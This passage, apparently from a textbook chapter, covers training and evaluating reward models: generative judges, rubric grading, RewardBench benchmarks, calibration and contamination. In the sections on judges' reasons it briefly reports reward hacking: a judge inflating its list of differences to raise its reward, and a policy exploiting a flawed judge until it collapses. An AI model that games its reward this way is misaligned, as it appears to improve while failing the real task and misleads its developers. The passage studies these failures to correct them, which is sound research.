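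Whole-number scores also produce ties, which are rare with a scalar head. If every response in a GRPO group gets a 7, the policy learns nothing from that prompt. Pairwise judges have position bias, meaning that the verdict changes when the two responses swap places. On one benchmark, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct picked the right response 67.4% of the time in one order and 42.3% in the other. Whitehouse and colleagues measured flips and ties on a larger set of pairs, using an objective check to determine which response is correct.

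| Judge | Right in both orders, or higher score for the right response (%) | Flipped or tied (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, pairwise | 30.2 | 44.1 |
| J1 8B, pairwise | 39.1 | 36.8 |
| J1 8B, pairwise, rewarded for consistency | 43.9 | 28.7 |
| J1 70B, pairwise | 61.2 | 21.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, pointwise | 42.9 | 25.1 |
| J1 8B, pointwise | 53.8 | 9.4 |
| J1 70B, pointwise | 65.0 | 13.7 |

Much of the pointwise judges' lead on this measure comes from how it treats uncertainty. With ties broken at random, the 8-billion-parameter pointwise judge would be right 58.5% of the time, while the pairwise judge rewarded for consistency averages 58.3% over the two response orders. At 70 billion parameters, the figures are 71.9% for the pointwise judge and 72.6% for the pairwise judge. Scoring responses separately therefore removes position bias without making the judge noticeably more accurate.

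A written judgment is easier to inspect than a scalar score. If a policy starts putting every answer in bullet points, a developer can search the judgments for praise of formatting. With a scalar model, the developer has to run an experiment to find the cause, such as rescoring the same answers without the bullets.

### Judges that only follow a prompt

The simplest generative reward model is an existing language model with a judging prompt. This works much better with large models. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (Wang, Brahman and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models with at most 8 billion parameters on four parts of RewardBench 2. Their average scores under three prompting methods ranged from 17% to 21%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four responses. Scores that low probably reflect tied or unusable verdicts as well as poor judgment.

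The test format also mattered. One of the models, Qwen3-8B, scored between 15% and 32% in that study, which limited output to 512 tokens. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same model on pairs made from the same benchmark, where chance is 50%, and it was right 82.7% of the time. A developer should therefore test a prompted judge with the same prompt, number of responses and token limit that policy training will use.

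Wang, Brahman and colleagues propose a reward that doesn't require small models to make a judgment. The model is given only the response and predicts the instruction that led to it, and the reward is the word overlap between the predicted and real instructions. This raised the average to 34.5%. The method is good at catching off-topic answers, but it is unsuitable for one-word answers and for requests that the policy should refuse.

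### Training DeepSeek-GRM

Developers can also fine-tune a judge on written critiques and then improve it with reinforcement learning. Liu, Wang and colleagues did both, starting from the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model.

For the fine-tuning stage, an older DeepSeek model judged each training item three times. The researchers discarded items the model got right every time and judgments that disagreed with the label. They also collected some critiques by telling the model which response was best. These critiques sometimes gave the known answer without the reasoning. The final set had 186,000 critiques, mixed with about a million general instruction examples.

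In the second stage, the researchers used GRPO to train the judge on 237,000 items, with the judge writing four judgments for each. A judgment received a reward of +1 if it gave the response labeled best the highest score, and −1 otherwise. The researchers set the KL penalty at 0.08, the most stable of the four values they tried. When the penalty was too small, the judge tended to collapse on some kinds of data, such as ordinary chat.

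Fine-tuning alone gave an average of 68.8, and reinforcement learning raised it to 69.9. A Bradley-Terry model built on the same base with compatible data scored 68.6, so a single judgment was only slightly better than a scalar score. Where an objective check determined the right answer, the scalar model scored much higher, 66.7 to 59.8. Reinforcement learning also helped without the critiques, raising the score of a model trained only on general instructions from 66.1 to 68.7.

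### Training J1

Whitehouse and colleagues took their preference labels from how they built each pair of responses, rather than from people. For 17,000 real user prompts, they had a language model write a distorted version of each request and answer it, which produced a response that was likely to be worse. For 5,000 math problems, they used a response with a wrong answer as the rejected one.

Each pair appeared in both orders within the same training batch. In the basic version, GRPO training used a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. In the consistency version, the judge earned the reward only if it was right in both orders. The pointwise judge scored the two responses separately and earned the reward if it gave the better one a higher score. Adding penalties for wrong verdicts and rewards for correct formatting did not improve results overall.

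On a benchmark that combines human preferences with objectively checked answers, the 70-billion-parameter judge scored 69.6, up from 65.8 before judge training. Nearly all of the gain came from the checked answers, where accuracy rose from 65.7% to 72.9%. Agreement with human preferences barely changed, from 65.9% to 66.3%. Training on artificially spoiled answers seems to teach a large model to find errors but not to predict which of two acceptable answers people will prefer. An earlier judge trained on the same pairs with DPO scored 67.9, so generating new judgments during training probably helped.

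*RM-R1* (2025) also trains judges to reason before they choose. Its two 7-billion-parameter judges scored 59.7% and 68.1% on the Hard pairs of RM-Bench, where the worse answer has the more elaborate style. An older 8-billion-parameter scalar model from Skywork scored 46.6%. But the scalar Skywork-Reward-V2, trained on cleaner data, scored higher than all three, so a reward model can also avoid being misled by style without writing out its judgment.

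This kind of training uses policy optimization to train the reward model. The judge is the policy, each labeled pair is a prompt, and the reward is verifiable because a program can compare the verdict with the label. The labels stay fixed, as in supervised learning, but the developer also has to choose a group size and a KL penalty and watch for collapse. Data selection changes too, because a pair gives GRPO no training signal if every judgment earns the same reward. Two projects from November 2026 therefore kept only pairs that the judge got right in two to six of eight attempts.

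### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A judge that guesses between two responses earns the reward half the time, whatever reasons it writes. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that judges often reached the correct verdict with a flawed critique. It contrasts this with mathematics, where invalid reasoning rarely leads to a correct answer because there are so many possible wrong answers.

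Lai and colleagues measure what they call spurious correctness, the share of correct verdicts whose reasons miss the real grounds for the preference. In their example, a user has frozen during a presentation. One response is better because it is more sympathetic, but the judge picks it for its bulleted list.

One study compared two judges, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, whose accuracy differed by less than a point on each of three benchmarks. On the HelpSteer3 pairs, 59.0% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had the wrong reasons, against 40.0% for Qwen3-14B. The researchers then trained the same policy with each judge. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B improved while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. This fits the idea that a policy exploits whatever the judge responds to, but the comparison covers only two judges, which also differ in size and training.

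The measure has a weakness too, because Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference reasons and decided whether each judge's reasons matched them. It had the lowest error rates of any model tested, between 1.6% and 5.6%, which is unsurprising because it was compared with its own references.

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used reasons written by human annotators instead. One prompt asked for ads of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, picked the right response, but for different reasons. o3 checked the length and noticed that the other response never named the product, while o3-mini praised the emoji and the heading "Under 100 Characters". o3 found three of the annotators' four reasons, and o3-mini found none. Across the benchmark, even the best models recovered only about 40% of the human reasons. Some of these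 omissions may be harmless, since two careful people could also list different reasons for the same choice.

### Rewarding the reasons as well as the verdict

One remedy is to withhold the reward unless both the verdict and the reasons are right. When Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on verdicts alone, its rate of spurious correctness on HelpSteer3 rose from 40.0% to 46.9%. Requiring sound reasons lowered the rate to 29.2% and slightly improved accuracy. Wang, Liu and colleagues multiply the reward for the verdict by a score for how well the reasons match those given by humans. This raised the match from 25% to 37%, and a policy trained with the resulting judge improved by 7% on creative writing.

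Two papers from November 2026 describe methods for supervising the steps of the evaluation in more detail. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a judge called STEP-GRM, which writes a list of criteria, compares the responses on each one and then picks a winner. A separate model with fixed weights also compares the responses, one criterion at a time, without seeing the judge's final choice. The judge earns extra reward when the two agree, so it can't just mark its overall choice as the winner on every criterion. During training, the researchers also show the judge a good reference rubric and reinforce the parts of its own evaluation that the rubric makes more likely.

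*RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) has the judge first list the differences between the responses and mark which ones matter. It then multiplies the reward for a correct verdict by the share of reference evidence that the judge found. Each claim can match only one piece of evidence, and only a limited number of claims count. Without that limit, the judge learned to list 8.1 differences per pair instead of 3.3, a small case of reward hacking by the reward model itself.

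Both papers tested 8-billion-parameter or smaller judges on data from HelpSteer3, with these results:

| Training | STEP-GRM: correct verdicts (%) | STEP-GRM: correct on matched criteria (%) | RIGHTDIFF: correct verdicts (%) | RIGHTDIFF: correct verdicts resting on wrong evidence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 72.8 | 58.6 | 74.5 | 10.8 |
| Reinforcement learning on the verdict | 74.9 | 54.3 | 75.1 | 22.5 |
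| Reinforcement learning on verdict and reasons | 76.7 | 65.8 | 77.7 | 4.6 |

In both cases, training on the verdict alone made the verdicts more accurate but the reasons worse, and a developer who tracked only accuracy would have seen only the improvement. The papers share a lead author and a pool of training data, so they are not fully independent, but their results agree with those of Lai and colleagues.

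The evidence on policies is weaker. The researchers used each judge to choose training pairs for DPO on a 7-billion-parameter model. The resulting policies averaged 48.8 and 48.7 across two chat benchmarks, compared with 47.1 for a policy trained with a scalar Skywork model. Neither comparison includes a judge trained on the verdict alone, so they don't show whether better reasons caused the gain.

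### Grading with a rubric

A rubric puts the standards for judging into text that a developer can edit. A fixed rubric may miss what separates two particular answers, so Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, have an ordinary language model write new criteria for each pair. A general guide, which they call a meta-rubric, tells the model how to choose and weight them. The judge first describes how the responses differ, then writes the criteria, and rates the first response against the second on each one from −2 (worse) to 2 (better). A program outside the judge computes the weighted average:

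s = Σ wₖvₖ / Σ wₖ

where vₖ is the rating on criterion k and wₖ is its weight. Suppose response A to the question about the sky gets a 2 for suiting a six-year-old (weight 5), a 0 for correctness (weight 4) and a −1 for detail (weight 1). Its score against B is 9/10, or 0.9. Where a program can check a requirement such as a word limit, the system adds a bonus for passing or a penalty for failing.

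The meta-rubric needs tuning, although the judge itself needs no training. Jia and colleagues trained another model to propose edits to the meta-rubric and kept those that brought the judge's choices closest to human choices on about 2,000 labeled pairs. Replacing the tuned meta-rubric with the original expert-written version lowered the judge's score on RewardBench 2 from 90.7 to 85.4.

During policy optimization, the system picks one response from a group at random and compares the others with it, because comparing every pair would take too many judgments. The researchers trained the same starting policy on the same data with three rewards. The resulting policies averaged 68.4 on five benchmarks with a scalar reward model, 69.4 when the rubric judge scored responses one at a time, and 71.3 with the full pairwise system.

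This is direct evidence that rubrics can help a policy, but most of the gain comes from one benchmark. On JudgeMark-v2, which tests how well a model judges writing, the score rose from 43.8 to 54.4. The average score on the other four benchmarks rose by about one point, and the score on one of them fell. The rubric judge also had 235 billion parameters, so its size may explain some of its advantage over the scalar model.

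The judge ran on 128 high-end graphics processors. Scoring took 45% of each training step, longer than generating the responses, and the 149-step run lasted about five days. Small judges reduce the compute the system needs but do poorly on precise instructions. With an 8-billion-parameter judge, the system scored only 26.9% on that part of RewardBench 2.

### Choosing a kind of reward

A verifiable reward is usually the best choice for any part of a task that a program can check. If the task is to write a 100-word product description, a word counter can check the length, but the writing needs some other reward. Using a language model to count the words takes more compute, and the model can miscount.

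A small scalar model suits work that needs many scores, such as a long policy optimization run or best-of-N sampling with a large N, but it requires a good set of preference pairs. It is also the natural starting point for a team with limited hardware, since small language models are unreliable judges without training or a carefully structured task.

A generative judge is worth the extra compute when judging a response well requires reasoning, such as checking whether an argument holds or a long answer meets every condition. It is also useful when a team has few labels but can run a strong language model. The team should check a sample of the judge's reasons as well as its verdicts, especially after reinforcement learning. If the judge is too slow to score every response, it can label pairs for training a scalar model, or review only the responses on which several scalar models disagree.

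Rubrics work best when people can describe what they want and expect to revise it. A company that changes its policy on medical questions can edit a sentence in the rubric and rerun its tests the same day, whereas a scalar reward model would need new comparisons and another training run. Rubrics help less with qualities that people recognize but can't describe, such as humor. For those, training a reward model on human comparisons is still more direct.

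## Testing a reward model on held-out data and benchmarks

The basic test for a scalar model, a written judge or an ensemble is how often it picks the better response on examples kept out of training. Developers usually run this test on their own test set, which matches their users and labels, and on public benchmarks, which let them compare the model with other people's.

### Building a test set

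The test set should contain only prompts that never appear in training. Suppose annotators ranked nine responses to each prompt, and the developer moves a random tenth of the resulting pairs into the test set. Each response in a test pair also belongs to seven other pairs, most of them in the training data, so the reward model can score well by memorizing which responses usually won. Splitting by prompt prevents this. Groups of near-identical prompts should also stay on one side of the split. Ouyang and colleagues achieved this by splitting their data by customer.

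Pairs that share a prompt carry less information than the same number of pairs from different prompts, so a developer should compute error bars by resampling prompts rather than pairs. The developer should choose the learning rate and other settings using a validation set whose prompts are in neither the training set nor the test set, because a test set used to choose the model no longer gives a fair estimate of its accuracy.

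Some annotators should label only test pairs. InstructGPT's reward models were about three points less accurate at predicting the preferences of labelers who had contributed no training data, and a test set labeled only by the training annotators would not have revealed this drop. Collecting several labels per test pair is also worth the cost, even if the training pairs have only one, because they show which pairs have a clear winner.

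Overall accuracy can hide large differences between clear and close pairs. Suppose annotators marked one response "much better" in half the test pairs and "slightly better" in the other half. One reward model is right on 90% of the clear pairs and 50% of the close ones, and another is right on 75% of the clear pairs and 65% of the close ones. Both score 70% overall. The first model is usually the better choice, because people often reverse a slight preference when asked again. The second model's higher accuracy on close pairs may reflect a habit its labelers share, such as a taste for longer answers. Reporting accuracy separately by topic, language and the difference in length between the two responses can reveal other weaknesses.

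### Checking calibration

A reward model is well calibrated if the win probabilities implied by its score gaps match the results, so that pairs given 80% come out right about 80% of the time. To check this, a developer converts each gap into a probability, groups the pairs by probability, and counts how often the label agrees in each group. Here is an invented result for 1,000 test pairs:

| Average predicted probability | Pairs | Share correct |
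|---|---|---|
| 55% | 400 | 54% |
| 80% | 500 | 68% |
| 95% | 100 | 80% |

This model is overconfident. A common summary, the expected calibration error, averages the differences and weights each group by its share of the pairs:

error = Σ (n_b / n) · |p_b − a_b|

where n_b is the number of pairs in group b, n the total, p_b the average prediction and a_b the share correct. The result here is 7.9 percentage points.

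This kind of overconfidence is easy to correct. Dividing every score by 1.8 shrinks the gaps between scores, so the predictions become about 53%, 68% and 84%, and the error falls to about one point. The developer should fit the divisor on the validation set. Accuracy stays the same because the order of the scores does not change.

Label noise also affects calibration. If 16% of labels are wrong on every kind of pair, a calibrated model should never predict more than 84%. A model that gives obvious winners a 97% chance will then look overconfident, even if it ranks all of them correctly.

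### RewardBench and RM-Bench

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), released in March 2024 by the nonprofit research institute Ai2, was the first widely used public test of reward models. It contains 2,985 prompts, each with one chosen and one rejected response. Of these, 358 cover ordinary chat, 456 harder chat, 740 safety, and 1,431 math and code. A reward model gets a pair right when it scores the chosen response higher, so guessing gives 50%. Where possible, the two responses differ in a way that someone can verify, such as a bug in a program or a wrong fact.

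*HelpSteer2-Preference* reports that the best of more than 140 models had reached 94.1 by October 1, 2024. Many of the pairs were easy. One group of chat questions paired a strong model's answer with a weak model's. The chosen answers averaged 2,283 characters and the rejected ones 646, so choosing the longer answer would have been right for most of them. Other groups favored the shorter response. Still, scores in the nineties leave little room to tell good models apart, especially if a few labels are wrong.

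Some of the top scores were also affected by contamination, the presence of test material in the training data. Lambert reported in a note titled *MagPie RewardBench Contamination* that several leading models had trained on Skywork's set of 80,000 preference pairs, which included prompts made with a method called Magpie. Magpie gives a language model an empty chat template and lets it write the user's message. Here the model was Llama 3.1 405B, and some of its messages overlapped with RewardBench. Lambert thought Meta had probably trained Llama on some of those prompts, though their exact origin was unclear. Skywork's developers may therefore have contaminated their data without using the benchmark themselves.

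Researchers usually look for such overlap by searching for runs of words or characters that occur in both the training and the test data, as Lambert explains in the textbook. For the second version of its dataset, Skywork removed examples that shared a run of more than seven words with RewardBench, according to *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*. Such a search can miss paraphrases and translations. The overlap probably wasn't the main reason for the models' strength, because Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model scored about the same on the newer RewardBench 2 before the cleanup (75.8) and after it (75.3).

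A benchmark can also lose value without a leak, because developers keep the data and settings that raise its score. Malik and colleagues found a sign of this when they compared scores on RewardBench and RewardBench 2. The scores correlated less strongly for other developers' models than for the team's own models, which had not been tuned to either benchmark. They suggest that other developers may have optimized for the original RewardBench. Those developers' models also vary more in design, which could weaken the correlation too.

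RM-Bench, released later in 2024, made the task harder by varying style separately from correctness. Models have since come to score much higher on it. In scores collected by Wang and colleagues, a 340-billion-parameter NVIDIA reward model averaged 69.5, while an 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model trained on the larger 40-million-pair set averaged 96.0, with 93.5 on the Hard pairs. RM-Bench drew on the same pool of prompts as RewardBench, so any model that has seen those prompts has an advantage on both.

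### How RewardBench 2 works

For RewardBench 2, released in 2025, Malik and colleagues wanted prompts that no reward model had seen. About 70% of the 1,865 prompts are unreleased questions that real users had asked chatbots. The researchers also checked the prompts against twenty common language model tests and found no overlap. Each prompt outside the Ties domain has one right response and three wrong ones, and the reward model has to score the right one highest.

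| Domain | Prompts | What makes a response right | How the researchers checked the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | It is accurate | GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to agree |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | It obeys an added rule, such as avoiding the letter u | A program tested the rule |
| Math | 183 | Its answer is correct | Majority vote among sampled answers, then a manual check of every item |
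| Safety | 450 | It declines a request it should decline | GPT-4o with a rubric for each kind of request, then a manual check |
| Focus | 495 | It answers the prompt given, not an altered one | A manual check of the method, not of every item |
| Ties | 102 | It is any one of several correct answers | Manual writing and checking, with some AI help |

Some of the wrong responses in Factuality contain ordinary mistakes, and others come from models instructed to insert subtle errors. The ordinary mistakes were harder for reward models to detect. GPT-4o first sorted responses into accurate and inaccurate. Claude then picked the most accurate response in each set of four, and the researchers discarded the roughly 30% of items on which the two models disagreed.

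These labels may still be unreliable. When the same version of Claude judged the finished benchmark, it picked the labeled response on only 73.3% of Factuality items, and GPT-4o did so on 56.8%. The instructions may partly explain this, because the benchmark asks for the best response overall or for a rating, while the labeling step asked about accuracy. But a judge's frequent disagreement with labels it helped to make suggests that some items have no obvious answer.

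In the test of precise instruction following, the same model writes all four responses to a prompt. Otherwise a reward model might have to choose between a well-written answer that breaks the prompt's rule and a poor one that obeys it, and there is no agreed way to rank those. The researchers also dropped rules so strict that obeying them ruined the answer.

For Math, the researchers sampled five solutions from each of several models and took the most common answer as the correct one. A small language model then graded each solution against that answer. Units, rounding and long-form answers caused enough grading errors that the researchers checked every item by hand.

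The Safety items leave out topics on which people reasonably disagree about what a model should do. In each item, such as a request for a guide to building a homemade tattoo gun, the right response declines and the three wrong ones comply. A reward model that always favored refusals would score very well. A developer who worries about needless refusals still needs a test like the 250 pairs in the original RewardBench in which the right response answered a harmless question that sounded dangerous.

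Focus tests whether a response stays on topic. For a question about the arguments for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, the wrong responses discuss the bomb's effects on diplomacy, the environment and public opinion. These responses could all be accurate and well written.

Ties works differently because a prompt can have many right answers. If the prompt asks for a color of the rainbow, a reward model should score red and green about equally and both well above brown. The score combines two tests. Every correct answer must score higher than every incorrect one, and the gap between the lowest correct score and the highest incorrect score must be larger than the spread among the correct ones. Suppose red gets 2.0, green 1.8 and violet 1.5, while brown gets 0.6. The gap is 0.9 and the spread is 0.5, so the model passes both tests. If red got 3.0 instead, the spread would be 1.5. The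 model would still rank every correct answer above brown, but it would fail the second test because it scored red far above other equally correct answers.

Malik and colleagues also found that reward models slightly favor text from the language model they were built on. The team therefore drew responses from 20 different models, so that no reward model would gain much from favoring its own family's style.

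### The leading scores

The final score is the plain average of the six domain scores. These were the top five at publication:

| Model | Average | Factuality | Math | Focus | Precise instructions | Safety | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (judge) | 77.2 | 65.7 | 81.1 | 86.7 | 55.3 | 90.9 | 83.4 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 76.7 | 78.5 | 69.9 | 95.4 | 37.2 | 95.8 | 83.2 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 76.5 | 74.1 | 69.9 | 90.3 | 41.9 | 96.4 | 86.2 |
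| Claude Opus 4 (judge) | 76.5 | 82.7 | 74.9 | 86.2 | 41.9 | 89.5 | 83.7 |
| Malik and colleagues' Llama 3.1 70B | 76.1 | 81.3 | 69.9 | 86.5 | 41.9 | 88.4 | 88.3 |

The two judges had a small advantage because the researchers had each one choose among the four responses and separately rate each response from 1 to 10, then reported the better result.

Scores on the benchmark by Malik and colleagues have risen a good deal since then. *Skill-RM* (June 2026) reports 84.1 for the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2, the highest score among the conventional reward models it compares, and 82.3 for a 32-billion-parameter rubric-based judge. The much larger rubric-based judge of Jia and colleagues has reached 90.7. A Stanford database with results for 188 models still lists the benchmark as unsaturated, but 90.7 is close to the level at which RewardBench stopped being useful.

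Some published scores come from a modified version of the test. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves out the Ties domain, uses 500 of the remaining 1,763 items to develop its method, and tests on the other 1,263. Its results can be used to compare the methods in the paper, but they shouldn't be ranked with the scores above.

### From pairs to four choices

Part of the difficulty of RewardBench 2 comes from its format. Suppose a reward model puts the right response above any given wrong one 90% of the time, and the three comparisons are independent. It then picks the right response from four with probability

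0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729

or about 73% of the time. By the same calculation, 94% accuracy on pairs becomes 83% on sets of four. Leading models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench, so roughly half of the drop could come from the extra wrong answers.

The comparisons are not independent, because all three involve the same right response. If that response gets an unusually high score, it is likely to win every comparison. For example, random guessing gets 50% on pairs and 25% on sets of four, but the formula predicts 12.5% for sets of four. If the scores of right and wrong responses follow two normal distributions of equal width, 90% on pairs corresponds to about 78% on sets of four.

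Real data fit this second calculation better. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) measured the same reward models' accuracy on pairs and on sets of four. One Skywork-Reward-V2 model was right on 70.0% of pairs. That implies 34% accuracy on sets of four if the comparisons are independent, and 47% if the scores are normally distributed. The measured accuracy was 49%.

### How large a gap has to be

The score on a test also depends on which questions happen to be in it. If a model is right on a share p of n independent items, the standard error is

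√( p(1 − p) / n )

The standard error of a 70% score on the 183 math items is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 183), or 3.4 points. A different set of 183 similar questions could easily have given 67% or 73%, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 63% to 77%.

A comparison of two models on the same test should count only the items that one gets right and the other gets wrong. Suppose that, out of 183 math items, model A alone is right on 18 and model B alone on 10. A leads by 8 items, or 4.4 points, with a standard error of roughly √(18 + 10) / 183, or 2.9 points, so the lead could well be chance. Gemini's 11.2-point lead in math over the three models at 69.9 is much harder to explain by chance.

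The average over all six domains is steadier, with a standard error of about 1.1 points for a model near the top. The top five at publication fell within 1.1 points of each other, so their order means very little. Picking the top model from a long list also tends to overstate its score. If 100 equally good models had independent errors of this size, the luckiest would score nearly three points above its true level. Models tested on the same items share some of their error, so the real effect is probably smaller.

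A larger test reduces sampling error but doesn't make the labels better. In *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, Frick, Li and colleagues collected 16,038 human preferences from Chatbot Arena, enough to reduce the standard error to about 0.4 points. Malik and colleagues tested 17 of their own reward models on these pairs. Excluding three that they had listed as weak, scores ranged from 49.8 to 72.6 on RewardBench 2 but only from 59.5 to 63.5 on the human preferences. Votes from ordinary users are noisy, and people don't always prefer the correct answer.

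A few weak models can make benchmarks appear to agree. Across the same 17 models, the correlation between RewardBench 2 and the human preferences is 0.89. It drops to about 0.46 without the three weak models, some of which the researchers had deliberately trained on reversed labels.

### Preferences that depend on the user

RewardBench 2 mostly tests whether a reward model can pick the correct response. For many requests, the best answer depends on who is asking, and Zhou and Li built *RMGAP*, released in May 2026, to test whether reward models can account for that. Each of its 1,097 items has four responses that differ in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. For each response, a language model wrote a prompt for which that response is the most suitable of the four. In an item about armed robbery, one prompt is a request for a precise legal definition, and another is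 a request for an explanation to use with teenagers at a community safety workshop. Each prompt also has two paraphrases, which are used to check whether the ranking stays the same when the wording changes.

On *RMGAP*, the best of 24 reward models picked the intended response 49.3% of the time, about twice the rate of guessing. The Skywork model that scored 84.1 on RewardBench 2 picked it 46.6% of the time. A high score on RewardBench 2 is therefore weak evidence that a reward model will adapt to what a user asks for. But every preference in *RMGAP* is written into the prompt, so the benchmark does not show how reward models handle preferences that users leave unstated. Language models wrote most of the preferences, and people checked only a fifth of the items.

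### Long research reports

AI research agents now write reports of several thousand words, far longer than the answers in most reward model training data. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) contains 331 sets of two to four such reports, with each set answering a single question. Reports in a set differ in length by at most about 10%, which removes the easiest shortcut, judging by length.

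On this material, large language models acting as judges did much better than conventional reward models. GPT-4.1 picked the better of two reports 91.9% of the time, compared with 68.1% for Skywork-Reward-V2 8B, the best conventional model. The judges did best when they read the reports side by side, although changing the order of the reports could shift accuracy by as much as 7 points. When they scored each report separately, accuracy on pairs fell by an average of 24.8 points, largely because they kept giving the same few scores, such as 80 and 85.

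The labels favor the judges to some extent, because language models assigned them using detailed rubrics and humans then checked them. One of those labelers was Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Gemini 2.5 Flash came first on average among the models tested. The benchmark is also small. Only 33 sets contain four reports, so one item changes the score on those sets by three points, and the standard error is about seven. But a gap of more than 20 points on 160 pairs is too large to be sampling error.

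Liu and colleagues manually reviewed 52 of the judges' mistakes and traced 63.5% to judging by the wrong criteria. Some judges also gave credit for dense tables and figures without checking whether the numbers were right. But models that scored higher on the reports also tended to score higher on RewardBench and RewardBench 2, so the older tests remain useful for a first selection.

### Choosing test cases by disagreement

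Two strong reward models both get most test items right, so those items are of little use for deciding which model is better. In *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) looked for items on which the models disagree. They collected five responses to each of 1,000 rewritten prompts and had ten reward models score them all. For each of the 45 possible pairings of reward models, they took the ten response pairs on which the two models differed most. Claude Sonnet 4 then chose the better response in each of the 450 cases.

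The ranking changed sharply. The table shows how often each model agreed with Claude in these cases, next to its scores on two ordinary benchmarks.

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | RMGAP, best of four | Agreement on disputed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 46.6 | 24.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 78.2 | 49.2 | 37.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 75.8 | – | 91.6 |
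| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 73.9 | 45.3 | 49.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 73.1 | 42.1 | 44.1 |

Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that fixed benchmarks overestimate some models. When two models disagree about a pair, only one of them can match Claude, so the ten agreement rates average about 50% no matter how good the models are. A rate of 24.9% therefore does not mean that the model is wrong three times out of four in normal use.

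The order may also have been affected by how the researchers rescaled each model's scores, setting the lowest to 0 and the highest to 1. If a model has a few extreme scores, this leaves small gaps between its other scores, so the most disputed pairs will tend to be those that the other model scores far apart. The other model is likely to be right about many of these pairs. Repeating the test with a second judge and a different rescaling would show how much of the change in order reflects real weaknesses. Developers can still use the method to find, with little effort, informative examples for people to label.

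### Reading a leaderboard for a particular use

The overall average is rarely the right figure to use. RewardBench 2 gives its 102 Ties prompts the same total weight as its 495 Focus prompts, so each Ties prompt counts almost five times as much as each Focus prompt. A team choosing a reward model for factual questions should start with the Factuality column, where Claude Opus 4 led Gemini 2.5 Flash by 17 points despite a lower average. The benchmark has no coding domain, so a team working on code needs another test.

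Best-of-N sampling is the use of a reward model most similar to RewardBench 2, because both involve picking one response from several. Lambert told VentureBeat, in *Your AI models are failing in production*, that developers who want to sample more answers or filter data can choose the best model for their domain and expect related results. Filtering needs more caution when it compares answers to different prompts, because RewardBench 2 only compares answers to the same prompt, and scores for different prompts may not share a scale.

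For policy optimization, a leaderboard is better for ruling out poor reward models than for choosing among good ones, because the fit between the reward model and the policy also matters. Malik and colleagues recommend using a top model's training recipe rather than the model itself.

Developers should then test a short list of candidate reward models on their own test set, using responses from the policy that the reward model will score. Scoring all of RewardBench 2 takes about eight minutes with an 8-billion-parameter model and half an hour with a 70-billion-parameter model, so labeling the responses will be the main expense in testing conventional reward models.

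## Whether a more accurate reward model trains a better policy

A reward model's benchmark accuracy predicts its results in best-of-N sampling fairly well, but is much worse at predicting the quality of a policy trained with it. Once a reward model is reasonably accurate, further gains in accuracy have often made no difference to the policy.

### Best-of-N sampling

Malik and colleagues tested how well RewardBench 2 predicts both uses. For best-of-N sampling, they had Tülu 3 8B SFT write 16 responses to each prompt from seven public tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge, reasoning, instruction following and chat, then graded the responses that each of 113 reward models picked. The linear correlation between the reward models' RewardBench 2 scores and these grades was 0.87. Scores in the Factuality domain predicted the grades best. Math scores predicted results in coding as well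 as mathematics. Scores in Focus and Ties, which test skills that none of the seven tests measured directly, were less predictive.

The choice of policy probably raised the correlation. The researchers also tried stronger policies but found that too many of the 16 responses were correct. If 15 of 16 answers are correct, even a poor reward model will usually pick a correct one. Benchmark differences will probably matter less to a developer with a strong policy, except on prompts that the policy often gets wrong.

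The link also appears in counseling dialogues. *PRMB* (2026) compared how reward models ranked on two benchmarks with how they ranked in best-of-N sampling. The rank correlation was 0.63 for RewardBench 2 and 0.70 for the paper's own counseling benchmark. The reported p-values imply that the paper tested only about nine reward models, far too few to tell the two correlations apart, and it measured quality by similarity to a reference counselor's reply. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) also reports that its benchmark for personalized answers predicted policy quality better than general benchmarks did, under both best-of-N sampling and PPO.

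### PPO with 17 reward models

Malik and colleagues then used 17 of their reward models to train the same policy with PPO. Before training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests. A version trained with DPO on the Tülu preference data averaged 60.3, which gives a target for the PPO runs.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Policy's average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu lineage, data including the Tülu pairs | 9 | 49.8 to 68.7 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
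| The same, but poor models | 3 | 6.1 to 42.0 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Tülu lineage, Skywork pairs only | 2 | 65.6 to 66.7 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct lineage | 3 | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

In the first group, a 19-point difference on the benchmark had no visible effect on the policy. The reward model that scored 49.8 trained a policy that averaged 60.2, and the one that scored 68.7 trained a policy that averaged 59.8. The three poor reward models did train worse policies.

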